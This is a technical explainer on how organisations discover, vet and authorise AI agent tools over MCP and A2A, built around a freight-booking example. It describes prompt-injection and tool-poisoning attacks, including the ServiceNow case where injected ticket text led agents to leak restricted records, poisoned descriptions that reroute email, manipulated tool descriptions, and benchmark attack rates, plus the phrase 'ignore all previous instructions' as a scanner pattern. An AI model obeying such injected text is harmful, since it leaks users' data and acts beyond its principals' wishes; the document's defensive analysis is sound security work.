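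These checks prevent one publisher from using another's name, but do not show whether the software is safe or the service is good. The registry leaves code scanning to others, and marketplaces that reuse its data can add their own checks and ratings. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. This policy goes further than UDDI's public registry, where nobody removed dead entries, but a working server with a misleading description can stay.

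An agent usually needs to know a provider's web domain before it can fetch the provider's A2A agent card from its standard address. The card can state which permissions each of the provider's agent's skills needs. It may also carry a signature that shows it came from that domain, but the skills it lists are the provider's own claims.

Some projects aim to give agents identifiers that work across companies. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes identifiers that no central authority has to issue. An organisation can derive one from its existing login system or issue its own, and others can use it to find the keys and addresses needed to check the agent. A signed "badge" contains the agent's description, which can be its A2A card. Anyone can check the badge without a prior relationship with the publisher. The check shows who issued the description, but AGNTCY treats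 trusting that issuer as a separate decision.

Suppose the manufacturer's search tool covers all these sources and returns three freight services:

| Candidate | Source | Advertised price | What the manufacturer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight broker's agent | Company catalogue | €280 | A colleague has approved the broker |
| Carrier's agent | Card on the carrier's domain | €265 | The card is the carrier's own |
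| Booking server | MCP Registry | €190 | The publisher controls a GitHub account |

All three fit within the €600 left after the filters. The cheapest would save €90, but the manufacturer knows least about it.

### A curated catalogue or open discovery

With a curated catalogue, the purchasing agent would see only the broker. Somebody has approved the broker, tested its agent and agreed terms, and knows whom to call if the lorry doesn't arrive. The purchasing agent is also less likely to confuse similar tools when the list is short. At PayPal, an administrator has to approve each server before its tools become searchable. But approval doesn't guarantee quality. Even the hand-curated servers in Afsar's sample often lacked safety annotations.

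Open discovery is most useful for needs that nobody foresaw. The four PayPal test queries without a matching tool included taking a screenshot and extracting text from a web page, which are ordinary tasks that public tools can do. Open discovery also lets new providers compete without waiting for each customer to approve them. If the manufacturer ships filters every month, the cheapest candidate would save it €1,080 a year, which could easily pay for a proper review.

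A curated catalogue is easier to justify for tools that spend money or handle private data, because the harm from one bad choice can far exceed the savings from a cheaper provider. The agent can still search openly and propose new tools, provided a person approves each one before the agent connects to it. Open discovery at run time is easier to defend for looking up public information, although even a read-only tool carries some risk because the model reads the text it returns.

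### Hiding tools and refusing calls

A company can also keep a large catalogue but show each agent only the tools its user is allowed to use. This saves tokens and keeps the agent from proposing calls that would fail. In Alibaba's gateway, the same policy governs listing, searching and calling, so a user without access to a tool cannot find or call it.

SCOUT is less strict by default and searches all active servers, although Saha and colleagues present filtering by user permissions as one of its main features. A second mode searches only servers the user has added, which may not match what the company allows that user to do.

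Hiding a tool doesn't prevent an agent from calling it. The model may get the name from an earlier conversation or a document, or guess it from the names of similar tools. The host may also still have a tool list from before the user lost access. SCOUT's tool descriptions include an instruction never to guess a name, but the model can fail to follow it. The gateway or the service therefore has to check permission again when the call arrives.

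### Descriptions written to win

Providers write the descriptions that models use to choose tools, so a provider can gain customers by changing the text alone. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested pairs of identical tools. When one description also claimed that its tool was the most effective and should be used whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often as the other.

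*ToolTweak* (2025) automated the process by repeatedly editing a tool's name and description, which raised its selection rate among agents from about 20% to as much as 81%. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) reports that an attacker does not need access to the target. They can collect public tools, set up a substitute agent and revise their tool's description until that agent picks the tool for many versions of the same request. The description is meant to still read naturally, so that a reviewer finds nothing obvious to object to.

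The tool may work exactly as advertised, in which case the customer merely pays too much. If it is malicious, a higher ranking brings it more victims. (Hidden instructions in a definition are a separate danger.)

*ToolTweak* tested two defences that made selection more even. One paraphrases every description, and the other filters out text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filter will probably miss descriptions that attackers have written to sound natural. A better defence would be for the host to compare candidates using information that providers can't write themselves, such as the contract price and past deliveries. For the three freight services, ordinary code could do this before the model reads the descriptions.

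### Out-of-date lists

A list can be wrong before its time limit expires. Suppose the broker changes the unit of its `quantity` field from pallets to kilograms. An agent with the old definition enters 2, meaning two pallets, and books space for two kilograms. The call succeeds, so the host gets no error that would prompt it to fetch a new list.

Search indexes add their own delay. SCOUT checks for changed servers every 15 minutes, so its results can be up to 15 minutes out of date unless somebody forces an update. A faulty or malicious server could also set a very long time limit. McCaffrey considers this risk minimal because hosts can ignore the limit, but that protects only hosts that set their own maximum.

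### ServiceNow agents that found each other

In 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how discovery between agents could expose private records in ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for support tickets. This was possible because, by default, ServiceNow offered language models that supported agent discovery, grouped agents deployed in the same place into one team, and marked each published agent as discoverable. These settings let an agent that could not finish a task get help from another on its team, often without administrators realising it.

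Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. This user put instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent treated the text as part of its task and enlisted a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

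The agents had the administrator's privileges because they ran with the authority of whoever started the task, not of the person who wrote the ticket. This is another example of the confused deputy, except that discovery supplied the tool the first agent lacked. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its main remedies do not require the product. AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of a tool that can change records or send email, and that companies put agents with different duties in separate teams. An agent that only reads tickets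 could not then find one that can edit them.

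## Checking a tool and its provider before connecting

The search results for the three freight services contain only names, prices and descriptions that their providers wrote. Before the host connects to one, somebody at the manufacturer has to check who publishes the service, what code will run and where, what the model will read in its definition, what data the service will send out, and what happens when any of these changes.

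### Who publishes the tool

A provider's name is easy to imitate. An attacker can publish a package whose name differs from a well-known one by a single letter, or give a tool on their own server the same name as one the company already uses. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes hosts that look up a tool by name alone, in public registries as well as in local software, so an attacker's tool can load in place of the real one. A host can avoid this by identifying each tool by both its server and its name.

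Registries don't reliably keep impostors out. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the security company OX Security reports getting a malicious test entry into 9 of 11 MCP registries.

A digital signature makes imitation harder. The publisher computes a hash of a package or agent card and signs the hash with a private key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The manufacturer still has to know whose key it is. If it takes the public key from the page that offers the package, an attacker who controls the page can supply a fake package and a key that matches it. A key or web address would be satisfactory evidence if it appears in an existing contract, or if the provider confirms it on a phone number the manufacturer already had.

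A signature proves where a file came from but doesn't prove that the file is safe. A criminal can sign malware with their own key, and an honest publisher can sign a package without noticing that an intruder has altered it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) lists missing integrity checks and supply-chain failures as separate threats, and they need separate remedies.

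### What code runs, and where

Some MCP servers run on the provider's computers, and others are programs that the customer downloads and runs. A downloaded server has the same rights as the host unless someone restricts it, so it may be able to read every file the employee can, including saved passwords. A remote server doesn't have this access, but the customer can't inspect its code.

For a downloaded server, the reviewer should have the exact version, a hash of the package, its source code, and a list of the files and network addresses it needs. The reviewer should also check that the package matches the source, because a publisher can show clean code and distribute a package built from different code. The host can then run the server in an isolated environment that allows access only to the listed files and addresses. Isolation limits what bad code can reach, but a tool can still misuse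 the access it needs to work, such as a mail tool's access to mail.

Written instructions can be as dangerous as code. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. In *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior.'*, a post that promotes a security product, Dumbris (2026) reports 341 malicious skills in the registry of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in January 2026. Many included instructions for the user to install a supposed prerequisite, which was malware. A scan of the skill's files could easily miss the malware because it was hosted on another site.

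### The dispute over locally launched servers

In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic publicly disagreed about who should stop local servers from running harmful commands. To start a local server, the host runs a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with the program over standard input and output (stdio). The development kits do not check that the command starts an MCP server.

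ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX Security's researchers came across the problem in GPT Researcher, a product that let users supply the command. They could run any command on the machine that hosted it. If the command did not start an MCP server, the user received an error message, but only after the command had run.

OX Security calls this a flaw in the protocol's design because Anthropic's official development kits contain the behaviour and every product built with them inherits it. Its researchers executed commands on six live platforms, and their reports led to more than ten entries rated high or critical in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They wanted Anthropic to restrict the kits, for example by allowing only approved commands, which would protect all these products at once. They argue that tens of thousands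 of developers will not each discover and fix the problem.

The exploits are good evidence of the problem, but OX Security's estimates of its reach (over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances) are less convincing, because a download does not show that an outsider can change the command.

Anthropic declined to change the design. In a statement quoted by ITPro, it said the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a malicious local server can execute any code once someone runs it. The development kit therefore does not try to defend the host against such a server, and anyone who wants isolation has to add it.

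Hirschberg (2026), a founder of ARMO, another security vendor, takes Anthropic's side in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*. He accepts that OX Security's exploits are real, but points out that Git, Jupyter, Docker and Visual Studio Code also run commands they find in files, and that some of them ask for less permission than MCP hosts do. He thinks the real faults were in products that let untrusted input reach the command.

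User permission protects the owner of a machine only if the owner gives that permission. In GPT Researcher, the user who supplied the command could be an attacker using somebody else's machine. OX Security also found that injected text could run commands through the code editor Windsurf without any action by the user. Anthropic's argument does not cover either case.

However, OX Security's remedy is weaker than it looks, because one of its own findings involved bypassing an approved list through the arguments of npx, a program that downloads and runs packages. An approved list that includes npx therefore allows almost anything. Hirschberg is probably right that no change to one development kit will solve the problem, since an agent that can edit files can plant a command in many other places. A company should prevent both outsiders and the agent from writing to these configuration files.

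Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires hosts with one-click installation to show the whole command, warn that it is dangerous and wait for approval. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal for such a rule, notes that Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had consent dialogs. These dialogs help when the command looks suspicious, but a command such as `npx freight-booking` looks harmless whatever the package contains. Isolation would do more to limit the damage from a bad package, but *Security Best Practices* only recommends it.

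### What the definition tells the model

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition. The model reads every definition before it proposes a call, so a poisoned one can change how it uses other tools. Suppose a freight tool's description includes a rule that all email about deliveries must go through a certain address for secure routing. When the employee asks the agent to write to the filter supplier, the model may enter that address as the recipient in the company's own mail tool, which would then send the email there without the freight tool ever running.

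In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks succeed. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, gave the model a server's tools plus one poisoned tool, and made an innocent request. An attack succeeded if the model proposed the harmful call using a genuine tool. They report 1,348 cases, though their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 settings of 16 models. The rate was 72.8% for o1-mini and 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off. The most effective attacks changed one detail of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction rather than identified it as dangerous.

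Each of the attack texts contained a condition that triggers the action, the action itself, and a plausible reason for it. Attack texts designed for tool results contain only the action, and almost none worked when Wang and colleagues put them in tool definitions.

They conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The evidence for this is mixed. Turning on reasoning more than doubled the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3. But vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size, and with reasoning on, the second-smallest model was the least vulnerable.

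These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. *MCPTox* also counted proposed calls, which a host could still have refused.

### Newer tests of tool poisoning

*When the Manual Lies* (2026) ran 32 poisoning cases on eight models from 2024 and 2025, and also recorded whether the user's own task succeeded. In the cases that tried to execute a command, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time and the model completed the user's task 99% of the time, so checking the agent's results would usually not have revealed the attack.

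In a July 2026 test, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* ran 18 models, including GPT-5.5, in 12 frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Tool-poisoning attacks succeeded in 17% to 24% of valid cases in Pydantic AI, Haystack, Google ADK, Semantic Kernel and LlamaIndex, but in only 4.6% in AG2. These averages include older models such as DeepSeek-R1, so they do not show how well the best current models resist. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), earlier studies found that the choice of model matters much more than the framework, which is hard to reconcile with the low figure for AG2.

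*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared model generations using tools that web pages offer to agents in a browser. Five of its attacks relied on how the attacker worded a tool's description. Their average success rate fell from about 39% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the five never worked on Claude Opus 4.6, but one worked half the time. Two further attacks relied on the presence of a malicious tool rather than its wording, and these still succeeded at least 94% of the time on average.

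The tests use different attacks, so their percentages don't form a trend. Newer models do seem to resist deceptive wording somewhat better, but not well enough for a company to rely on them instead of reviewing tools before connecting.

### Reviewing and scanning definitions

A reviewer needs the full text of every tool definition, as the model will receive it. Since a server can tailor its list of tools to each user, the reviewer should fetch the list with the account the agent will use. A definition passes if it describes only its own tool and gives no instructions about other tools, unrelated files or the recipients of messages. An agent card needs the same check if the model will read it.

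Scanners can do an initial check by searching tool definitions for suspicious commands. Legitimate definitions can also contain commands, such as PayPal's instruction never to guess a tool name, so a scanner that flags every command will produce many false alarms. If it looks only for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", it will miss a malicious instruction worded as a polite rule about secure routing.

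People still need to check the results of even a fairly accurate scanner. Suppose 10 tools in a catalogue of 1,000 are malicious, and a scanner detects 90% of those but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It will raise 108 alarms, of which 99 are false, and miss one malicious tool. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the scanner's miss rate and false alarm rate, measured on attacks that the vendor did not write. The NSA names four scanning products for MCP, mainly for finding exposed or outdated servers on a company's network, but gives no miss rates for them.

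### What data the tool sends out

A remote provider receives everything in the call and may store it or pass it to subcontractors. To book a lorry, the provider needs the pickup and delivery addresses, the load's size and weight, and a date. If the input format also asks for the purchase contract or a summary of the conversation, the manufacturer should ask why. Good evidence of careful data handling would be an input format with only the necessary fields, and a contract that names the subcontractors and limits how long the provider keeps the data.

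A tester can run a downloaded server on made-up data and record every connection it opens. The company can then allow connections only to the expected addresses, as the NSA recommends. Some leaks will still get through, because the server can misuse an address it needs.

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, was copying its users' messages to an outsider. One added line of code put the outsider's address in the blind-copy field of every email. The copies left through Postmark's own service, so a filter that allowed connections only to Postmark would not have stopped them. A test that checked the recipients of each email would have caught the problem, but only if someone had run it on a version with the added line.

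Reviewing tools one at a time also cannot rule out harm from a combination of honest tools.

### When an approved tool changes

The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp worked normally, and the publisher added the harmful line of code in version 1.0.16. A customer could have reviewed the package carefully, approved it and then received the harmful version in an automatic update. A signature would not have helped, because the same publisher released the earlier versions and the harmful one.

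The remedy is to install an exact version, record its hash and review the differences before each update. This delays security fixes as well as attacks, so someone has to review updates promptly. The hash check covers only the files with recorded hashes. If a program downloads more code when it starts, the reviewer has to find that code and pin it too.

Tool definitions can also change, often without the user knowing. The NSA warns that a server the user has approved can often gain new abilities without a new request for consent. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new instruction made the host reveal messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

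A host can detect such a switch by storing a hash of each definition when a person approves it. Whenever the host fetches the list again, it recomputes the hashes and withholds any tool whose hash has changed until someone approves the new definition. Hirschberg recommends a similar rule for the commands that start local servers, based on direnv, a programmer's tool that asks for permission again after any edit to its configuration file.

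Hash checks have several gaps:

- They cover the definition but not the program behind it. The change to postmark-mcp needed no change to the tool's description.
- They do not cover results, which can contain new instructions every time.
- Pinning one tool does not protect it from another. In *MCPTox*, the genuine tools stayed the same and a new neighbour changed how the model used them, so the host has to treat every added tool as a change.
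- Frequent harmless edits teach people to approve without reading. Showing only the changed words helps, as does sorting the fields before computing the hash so that a change in their order doesn't raise an alarm.

### Checking a program on somebody else's computer

Hashing a package works when the customer runs the package. But the provider of a remote server can replace the program at any time, and the customer receives only its answers. Remote attestation is meant to deal with this. A trusted component on the provider's machine, often a security chip, hashes the software and signs the hashes together with a random number from the checker, so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The checker then compares the hashes with those of the approved program.

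The timing of this check matters, because the provider could pass it at connection and swap the program a minute later. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, propose a design that ties a recent check to each risky call:

1. The host states the limits of the call, such as which tool it may use, on which record, with what range of values, and which other services may take part.
2. A verifier checks the program that is due to handle the call and signs a result with a short lifetime.
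3. A separate service issues a lease, which is a short-lived permission for this one call. It names the approved program, the caller's key and the limits.
4. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease immediately before the tool runs, and refuses the call if anything doesn't match.

Ding and colleagues compared this with four weaker designs by simulating four kinds of ordinary task and six kinds of attack, each repeated ten times. The first design relied only on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to a service. The last column gives the response time that 95% of normal calls stayed within.

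| What the design checks | Attacks blocked | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth access only | 0% | 12.2 ms |
| OAuth, plus the program at connection | 0% | 17.3 ms |
| Limits on the request and order of steps | 83% | 11.1 ms |
| A short-lived permission with limits | 67% | 11.6 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | 100% | 15.3 ms |

All five designs let every ordinary task through. The third design blocked five of the six kinds of attack without checking the program, so most of the benefit in this test came from limits on the request. A second experiment gives better evidence for attestation. When Ding and colleagues removed the checks on the program from the full design, 30 of 190 attacks got through, all involving a compromised, substituted or mismatched program.

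The design's protection also depended on how old a check could be when the call arrived. With a maximum age of 50 milliseconds, the design stopped every attack that swapped the program between check and call. It stopped 60% of them at 500 milliseconds and none at five seconds. The exact thresholds depend on the timing of the simulated attacks, but the results show why one check at connection is not enough.

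The results fall far short of proving that the design works in practice. Ding and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves and simulated the attestation in most of the experiments. They also tried a software version of a security chip, but it did not verify every relevant property of the program. The gate also has to control every route to the tool, and an attacker who takes over the gate defeats it. Prompt injection is outside the design's scope.

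Even perfect attestation would show only that the provider is running the expected program. An approved program that copies every email to a stranger would still pass. Someone also has to decide which program to expect and approve new measurements after each update. Work on this within the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is still under way, and the MCP Security Interest Group lists requirements for server identity, signed statements and attestation among its tasks.

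### The three freight services

Suppose the booking server is a package that the manufacturer would run itself, while the broker and the carrier run their own agents. The checks then give these results:

| Check | Broker's agent, €280 | Carrier's agent, €265 | Booking server, €190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Known firm; confirm that the card's address is the broker's | Controls the web domain; confirm that the domain belongs to the carrier | Controls a GitHub account; real identity unknown |
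| Code | Runs at the broker, closed to inspection | Runs at the carrier, closed to inspection | Needs a review, a fixed version and isolation |
| Definition | Read the card and record its hash | Read the card and record its hash | Read every tool definition and record its hash |
| Data sent out | Existing terms may cover it | Needs terms on storage and subcontractors | Needs a recorded test and terms with an identifiable firm |
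| Changes | Ask again if the card changes | Ask again if the card changes | Review every new version |

For this order, the manufacturer should use the broker. A colleague's approval of the firm doesn't automatically extend to its agent, but a phone call to confirm the address and a few minutes reading the card would resolve most of the remaining doubts. The manufacturer can't inspect the broker's program, so it should send only the details needed for the booking.

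The carrier may be just as reliable, but saving €15 would not justify accepting a new set of terms. Using the carrier could be worthwhile if the manufacturer ships often or the broker has no lorry available.

The booking server should fail the review for now. Even if its code is clean, the manufacturer would not know which company has agreed to collect the filters, or whom to hold responsible if nobody comes.

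## Getting access to another organisation's tool

Once the manufacturer has chosen its providers, its purchasing agent needs permission to call them. The filter supplier and the freight broker must each identify the agent and decide what it may do. A shared protocol saves less work at this step than at others. According to Model Context Protocol's July 2026 announcement, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation.

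### From a refused request to a token

MCP builds its login on the OAuth standard. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the whole flow. If the supplier shows contract prices only to known customers, the flow for its catalogue goes like this:

1. The host sends a request without a token. The catalogue server refuses it with error 401 and returns the address of a metadata file, usually with the scope the request needs, such as `prices:read`.
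2. The host fetches the file, which names the supplier's authorisation server. This is the program that logs users in and issues tokens, and another company may run it.
3. The host identifies itself to the authorisation server with a client ID.
4. The host opens the login page in the employee's browser. The employee logs in, sees which application wants access, and approves. The host's request includes the catalogue server's address in a field called `resource`.
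5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the host with a one-time code. The host exchanges the code for an access token and gives the `resource` address again.
6. The host attaches the token to every request. The catalogue server checks that the token is valid, covers the operation and is meant for this server.

The employee's password never reaches the host, and the model has no need to see the token.

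The code in step 5 passes through the browser, where an attacker may be able to intercept it. The host therefore generates a random secret before step 4 and sends only its hash to the authorisation server. It sends the secret itself in step 5, so an attacker who has the code but not the secret can't get a token. This check is called PKCE, and a host must refuse to continue if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for it.

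If the agent later tries to place an order with a token that covers only prices, the server returns error 403 and the missing scope. The host can then ask the employee for a wider token. Under the specification, the host should request the old scopes together with the new one, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs. As a result, the agent's token tends to gain permissions over a long task.

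The host also follows addresses supplied by servers it doesn't know. A malicious server can put an internal address in its metadata, such as the one where a cloud provider gives credentials to programs running on its machines. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that hosts accept only HTTPS addresses, block private network addresses and apply the same checks to redirects.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July version as turning past failures into non-negotiable requirements, though these apply only to developers who use MCP's authorisation, which is optional. The authorisation flow also covers only servers that a host reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's own machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings the host passes to it at startup.

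### Why a token must name its server

An access token works for whoever holds it, and the host sends it to the server with every request. Suppose one authorisation server issues tokens for both a catalogue and a mail service. If the mail service accepts any genuine token from that authorisation server, an attacker who controls the catalogue can use the token the agent sent there to read the employee's mail.

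The `resource` field prevents this. The authorisation server writes the intended server, called the audience, into the token, and the mail service rejects a token issued for the catalogue. According to *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a commentary by the security vendor Tigera, MCP has required this since June 2025. But the protection depends on the authorisation server, and some ignore the field. Even then, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the receiving server to confirm by some means that a token is meant for it, and to reject the token otherwise.

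A separate rule forbids a server to forward the token it received. Suppose the catalogue looks up stock levels at a warehouse company. It would be easy to pass the host's token along, but the warehouse might then assume that the catalogue had already checked it. Someone with a stolen token could use such a catalogue as a relay to extract data from the warehouse. Limits on the number of requests may stop working too, and the warehouse's logs may show the wrong caller, which makes an incident harder to investigate. The catalogue must instead act as a client of the warehouse and get a separate token from the warehouse's authorisation server. (How to show the warehouse on whose behalf the catalogue is asking is a problem of delegation.)

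The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol also addresses mix-up attacks. A host may have logins under way with several authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to get the host to send it a code issued by an honest one. Before opening the browser, the host must now record which authorisation server it expects. It must then check that the issuer named in the reply matches exactly, and if it doesn't, the host must not send the code anywhere. However, authorisation servers are only recommended, not required, to name themselves in the reply. If one neither does so nor advertises that it will, the host proceeds without the check. A future version is expected to make the field compulsory.

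### How the supplier learns which program is asking

The login page in step 4 has to show the employee which application wants access. The supplier may not already know the host, so its authorisation server needs a way to identify the host. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways to do this.

With advance registration, the host's developer signs up with the supplier and receives a client ID and sometimes a secret. This works well for firms that already deal with each other. Among firms that don't, each pair needs its own registration, just as each pair needed its own connector before MCP. Model Context Protocol describes it as impossible for every client to register with every authorisation server.

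Dynamic registration automates the sign-up. The host sends its name and a return address, and immediately gets an ID back. But any program can register under any name, so the ID proves almost nothing about which program registered. Auth0, a company that sells login services, adds that attackers can flood an authorisation server with registrations.

Dynamic registration also makes a version of the confused deputy attack possible against MCP servers that act as a front for another service. Take a server that gives agents access to a file storage company and uses one fixed client ID there for all its users. The attack described by Model Context Protocol then works as follows:

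1. An employee connects normally. The storage company sets a cookie in the browser to remember that the employee approved this client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, gives a return address they control, and sends the employee a link.
3. The employee clicks. The storage company finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
4. The MCP server sends its code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can reach the employee's files.

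The storage company has a record that the employee approved the MCP server, but it cannot detect that a different program started this request. The MCP server therefore has to ask the employee to consent to each client separately before it contacts the storage company, and it has to show the return address on the consent page.

The July 2026 version deprecates dynamic registration, which will keep working for at least twelve months. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) defines its replacement, a metadata file whose web address also serves as the client ID. The purchasing agent's ID might be `https://manufacturer.example/agent.json`. The file repeats this address and gives the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorisation server fetches the file, checks that the address in it exactly matches the client ID, and sends a code only to a return address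 listed in the file.

Trust then depends on the web domain, because an attacker can't normally change a file on somebody else's domain. Model Context Protocol's *Enable URL-based Client Registration* lets each service choose whether to accept any client with such a file or only those from certain domains. The supplier could accept only clients from its existing customers' domains.

The method is much weaker for programs on a user's own computer. Their return address is `localhost`, which means "this machine" on every computer. A malicious program can therefore present a well-known application's public web address as its own ID. If the employee recognises the name on the consent page and approves, the code goes to the malicious program. The specification requires the page to show the return address and recommends an extra warning, but few people will know how to interpret "localhost". A client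 that runs on a company's server can publish a public key through its metadata document and sign its requests with the matching private key. A desktop application can't rely on one private key shared by all its copies, because anyone with a copy could extract it.

### What A2A fixes and what it leaves open

The purchasing agent reaches the freight broker over A2A, which settles fewer of these questions. In A2A 1.0.1, the agent card lists the login methods that the receiving agent accepts, which can be API keys (fixed strings that work like passwords), ordinary web logins, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth) or certificates. The receiving agent must authenticate every request. If a task needs more authority partway through, the receiving agent can move it to a state called "auth required" and wait. The protocol does not specify how the caller obtains its credentials.

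| Question | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the caller learn how to log in? | Metadata file named in the server's refusal | Agent card |
| Which login method applies? | OAuth, if the server follows the authorisation specification | Any method the card lists |
| How does the caller get its ID? | Three methods in order of preference | Implementers decide |
| Must a token name one server? | Yes | Implementers decide |
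| What does each permission cover? | The server decides | The receiving agent decides |

Two agents that comply with A2A can therefore offer very different protection. One broker might give each customer a token that lasts an hour and works only for that broker. Another might issue an API key that never expires. The manufacturer can see from the card that the second broker uses API keys, but it has to ask how long the keys last and what they allow.

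### Proving which program is running

In the MCP flow above, an employee logs in through a browser. If the purchasing agent reorders filters at night, nobody is there to log in. The agent could use a stored password or API key, but anyone who copies it can impersonate the agent.

Workload identity avoids the need for a stored secret. The platform that starts a program, such as a cloud provider, has a record of which program it launched, on which machine and under which account. It puts this information in a signed, short-lived credential, which it gives to the program and keeps renewing. SPIFFE, an open standard for such credentials, gives each program a name such as `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing-agent`. If the broker has the public keys of the manufacturer's platform, it can check the signature, and the broker's authorisation server can accept the credential in place of a password.

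This usually proves less than remote attestation, because the broker relies on the platform's report of what it launched. It also identifies only the program, so the purchasing agent has the same workload identity whichever employee it works for, even when the model is following instructions from a stranger's email. When the agent acts for a particular employee, the broker needs evidence about the employee as well.

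### When the employer vouches for its employee's agent

A company with 500 employees and 20 MCP servers could face 10,000 consent pages, one for each employee on each server. According to Model Context Protocol, this slows adoption, leaves security teams without a consistent policy, and lets employees connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose a route through the company's identity provider, the service where employees log in to all their work software. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization uses it. With the filter supplier, it would work like this:

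1. The employee signs in to the host through the manufacturer's identity provider.
2. The host asks the identity provider for a signed statement addressed to the supplier's authorisation server. The identity provider checks company policy, for example that only purchasing staff may use this supplier.
3. The host presents the statement to the supplier's authorisation server. In the version Anthropic documents for services that connect to Claude, the authorisation server checks the signature, the intended recipient, the client ID and the expiry time. It also checks that the statement comes from the one issuer registered for this customer.
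4. The supplier's authorisation server issues an access token of its own, and the host uses it as before.

Step 4 matters because it lets the supplier decide what a token allows, even when the employer vouches for the employee. Atlassian, which supports the extension in its own products, says the supplier remains in charge of access tokens.

However, the employee no longer sees a consent page for each server. If an administrator enables 20 servers for everyone, every employee's agent connects to all of them at the first login. An attacker who takes over one of those agents through injected text can then try to use all 20. The manufacturer should enable the freight and catalogue tools only for its purchasing staff, which the extension makes easy.

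The route also works only where the supplier already accepts the manufacturer's identity provider. That is common between large software companies and their business customers, but much less common between a factory and a small haulier. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reported in July that the extension had reached stable status. At its launch, Okta was the first identity provider to support it. The hosts Claude and Visual Studio Code also supported it, as did seven services, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma.

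The extension is stable, but the OAuth proposal it is based on is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The metadata document is also an IETF draft, as is a more general method for carrying identity from one organisation's login system to another's. The IETF invited final comments on the general method until 11 May 2026, and *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a further version from June.

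| Draft | Version and date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | 04, 21 May 2026 | Working-group draft, expires 22 November 2026 |
| OAuth Client ID Metadata Document | 02, 6 July 2026 | Working-group draft |
| OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | 14, 2 June 2026 | Revised after the call for final comments |

Drafts can change in ways that break existing software. The July MCP specification cites version 00 of the metadata draft, although version 02 had come out three weeks earlier. Developers should therefore compare the two before building on either. OAuth 2.1, which MCP uses for the whole flow, is also a draft.

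### What servers do in practice

The most cited figures on how MCP servers handle credentials come from Skverer (2025), *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a report published in October 2025 by the security company Astrix. Astrix analysed more than 5,200 open-source server implementations and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived fixed secrets such as API keys, and 8.5% used OAuth. NHIMG's *MCP server security exposes hardcoded credential risk* adds from the same research that 79% of API keys were passed to the server through environment variables.

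These figures are based on published code rather than use, and they don't show that most developers ignore the specification. Many open-source servers run on the user's own machine, where, under the MCP specification, developers should take credentials from the environment instead of using the OAuth flow. This approach is weak because those credentials are often permanent keys with broad access.

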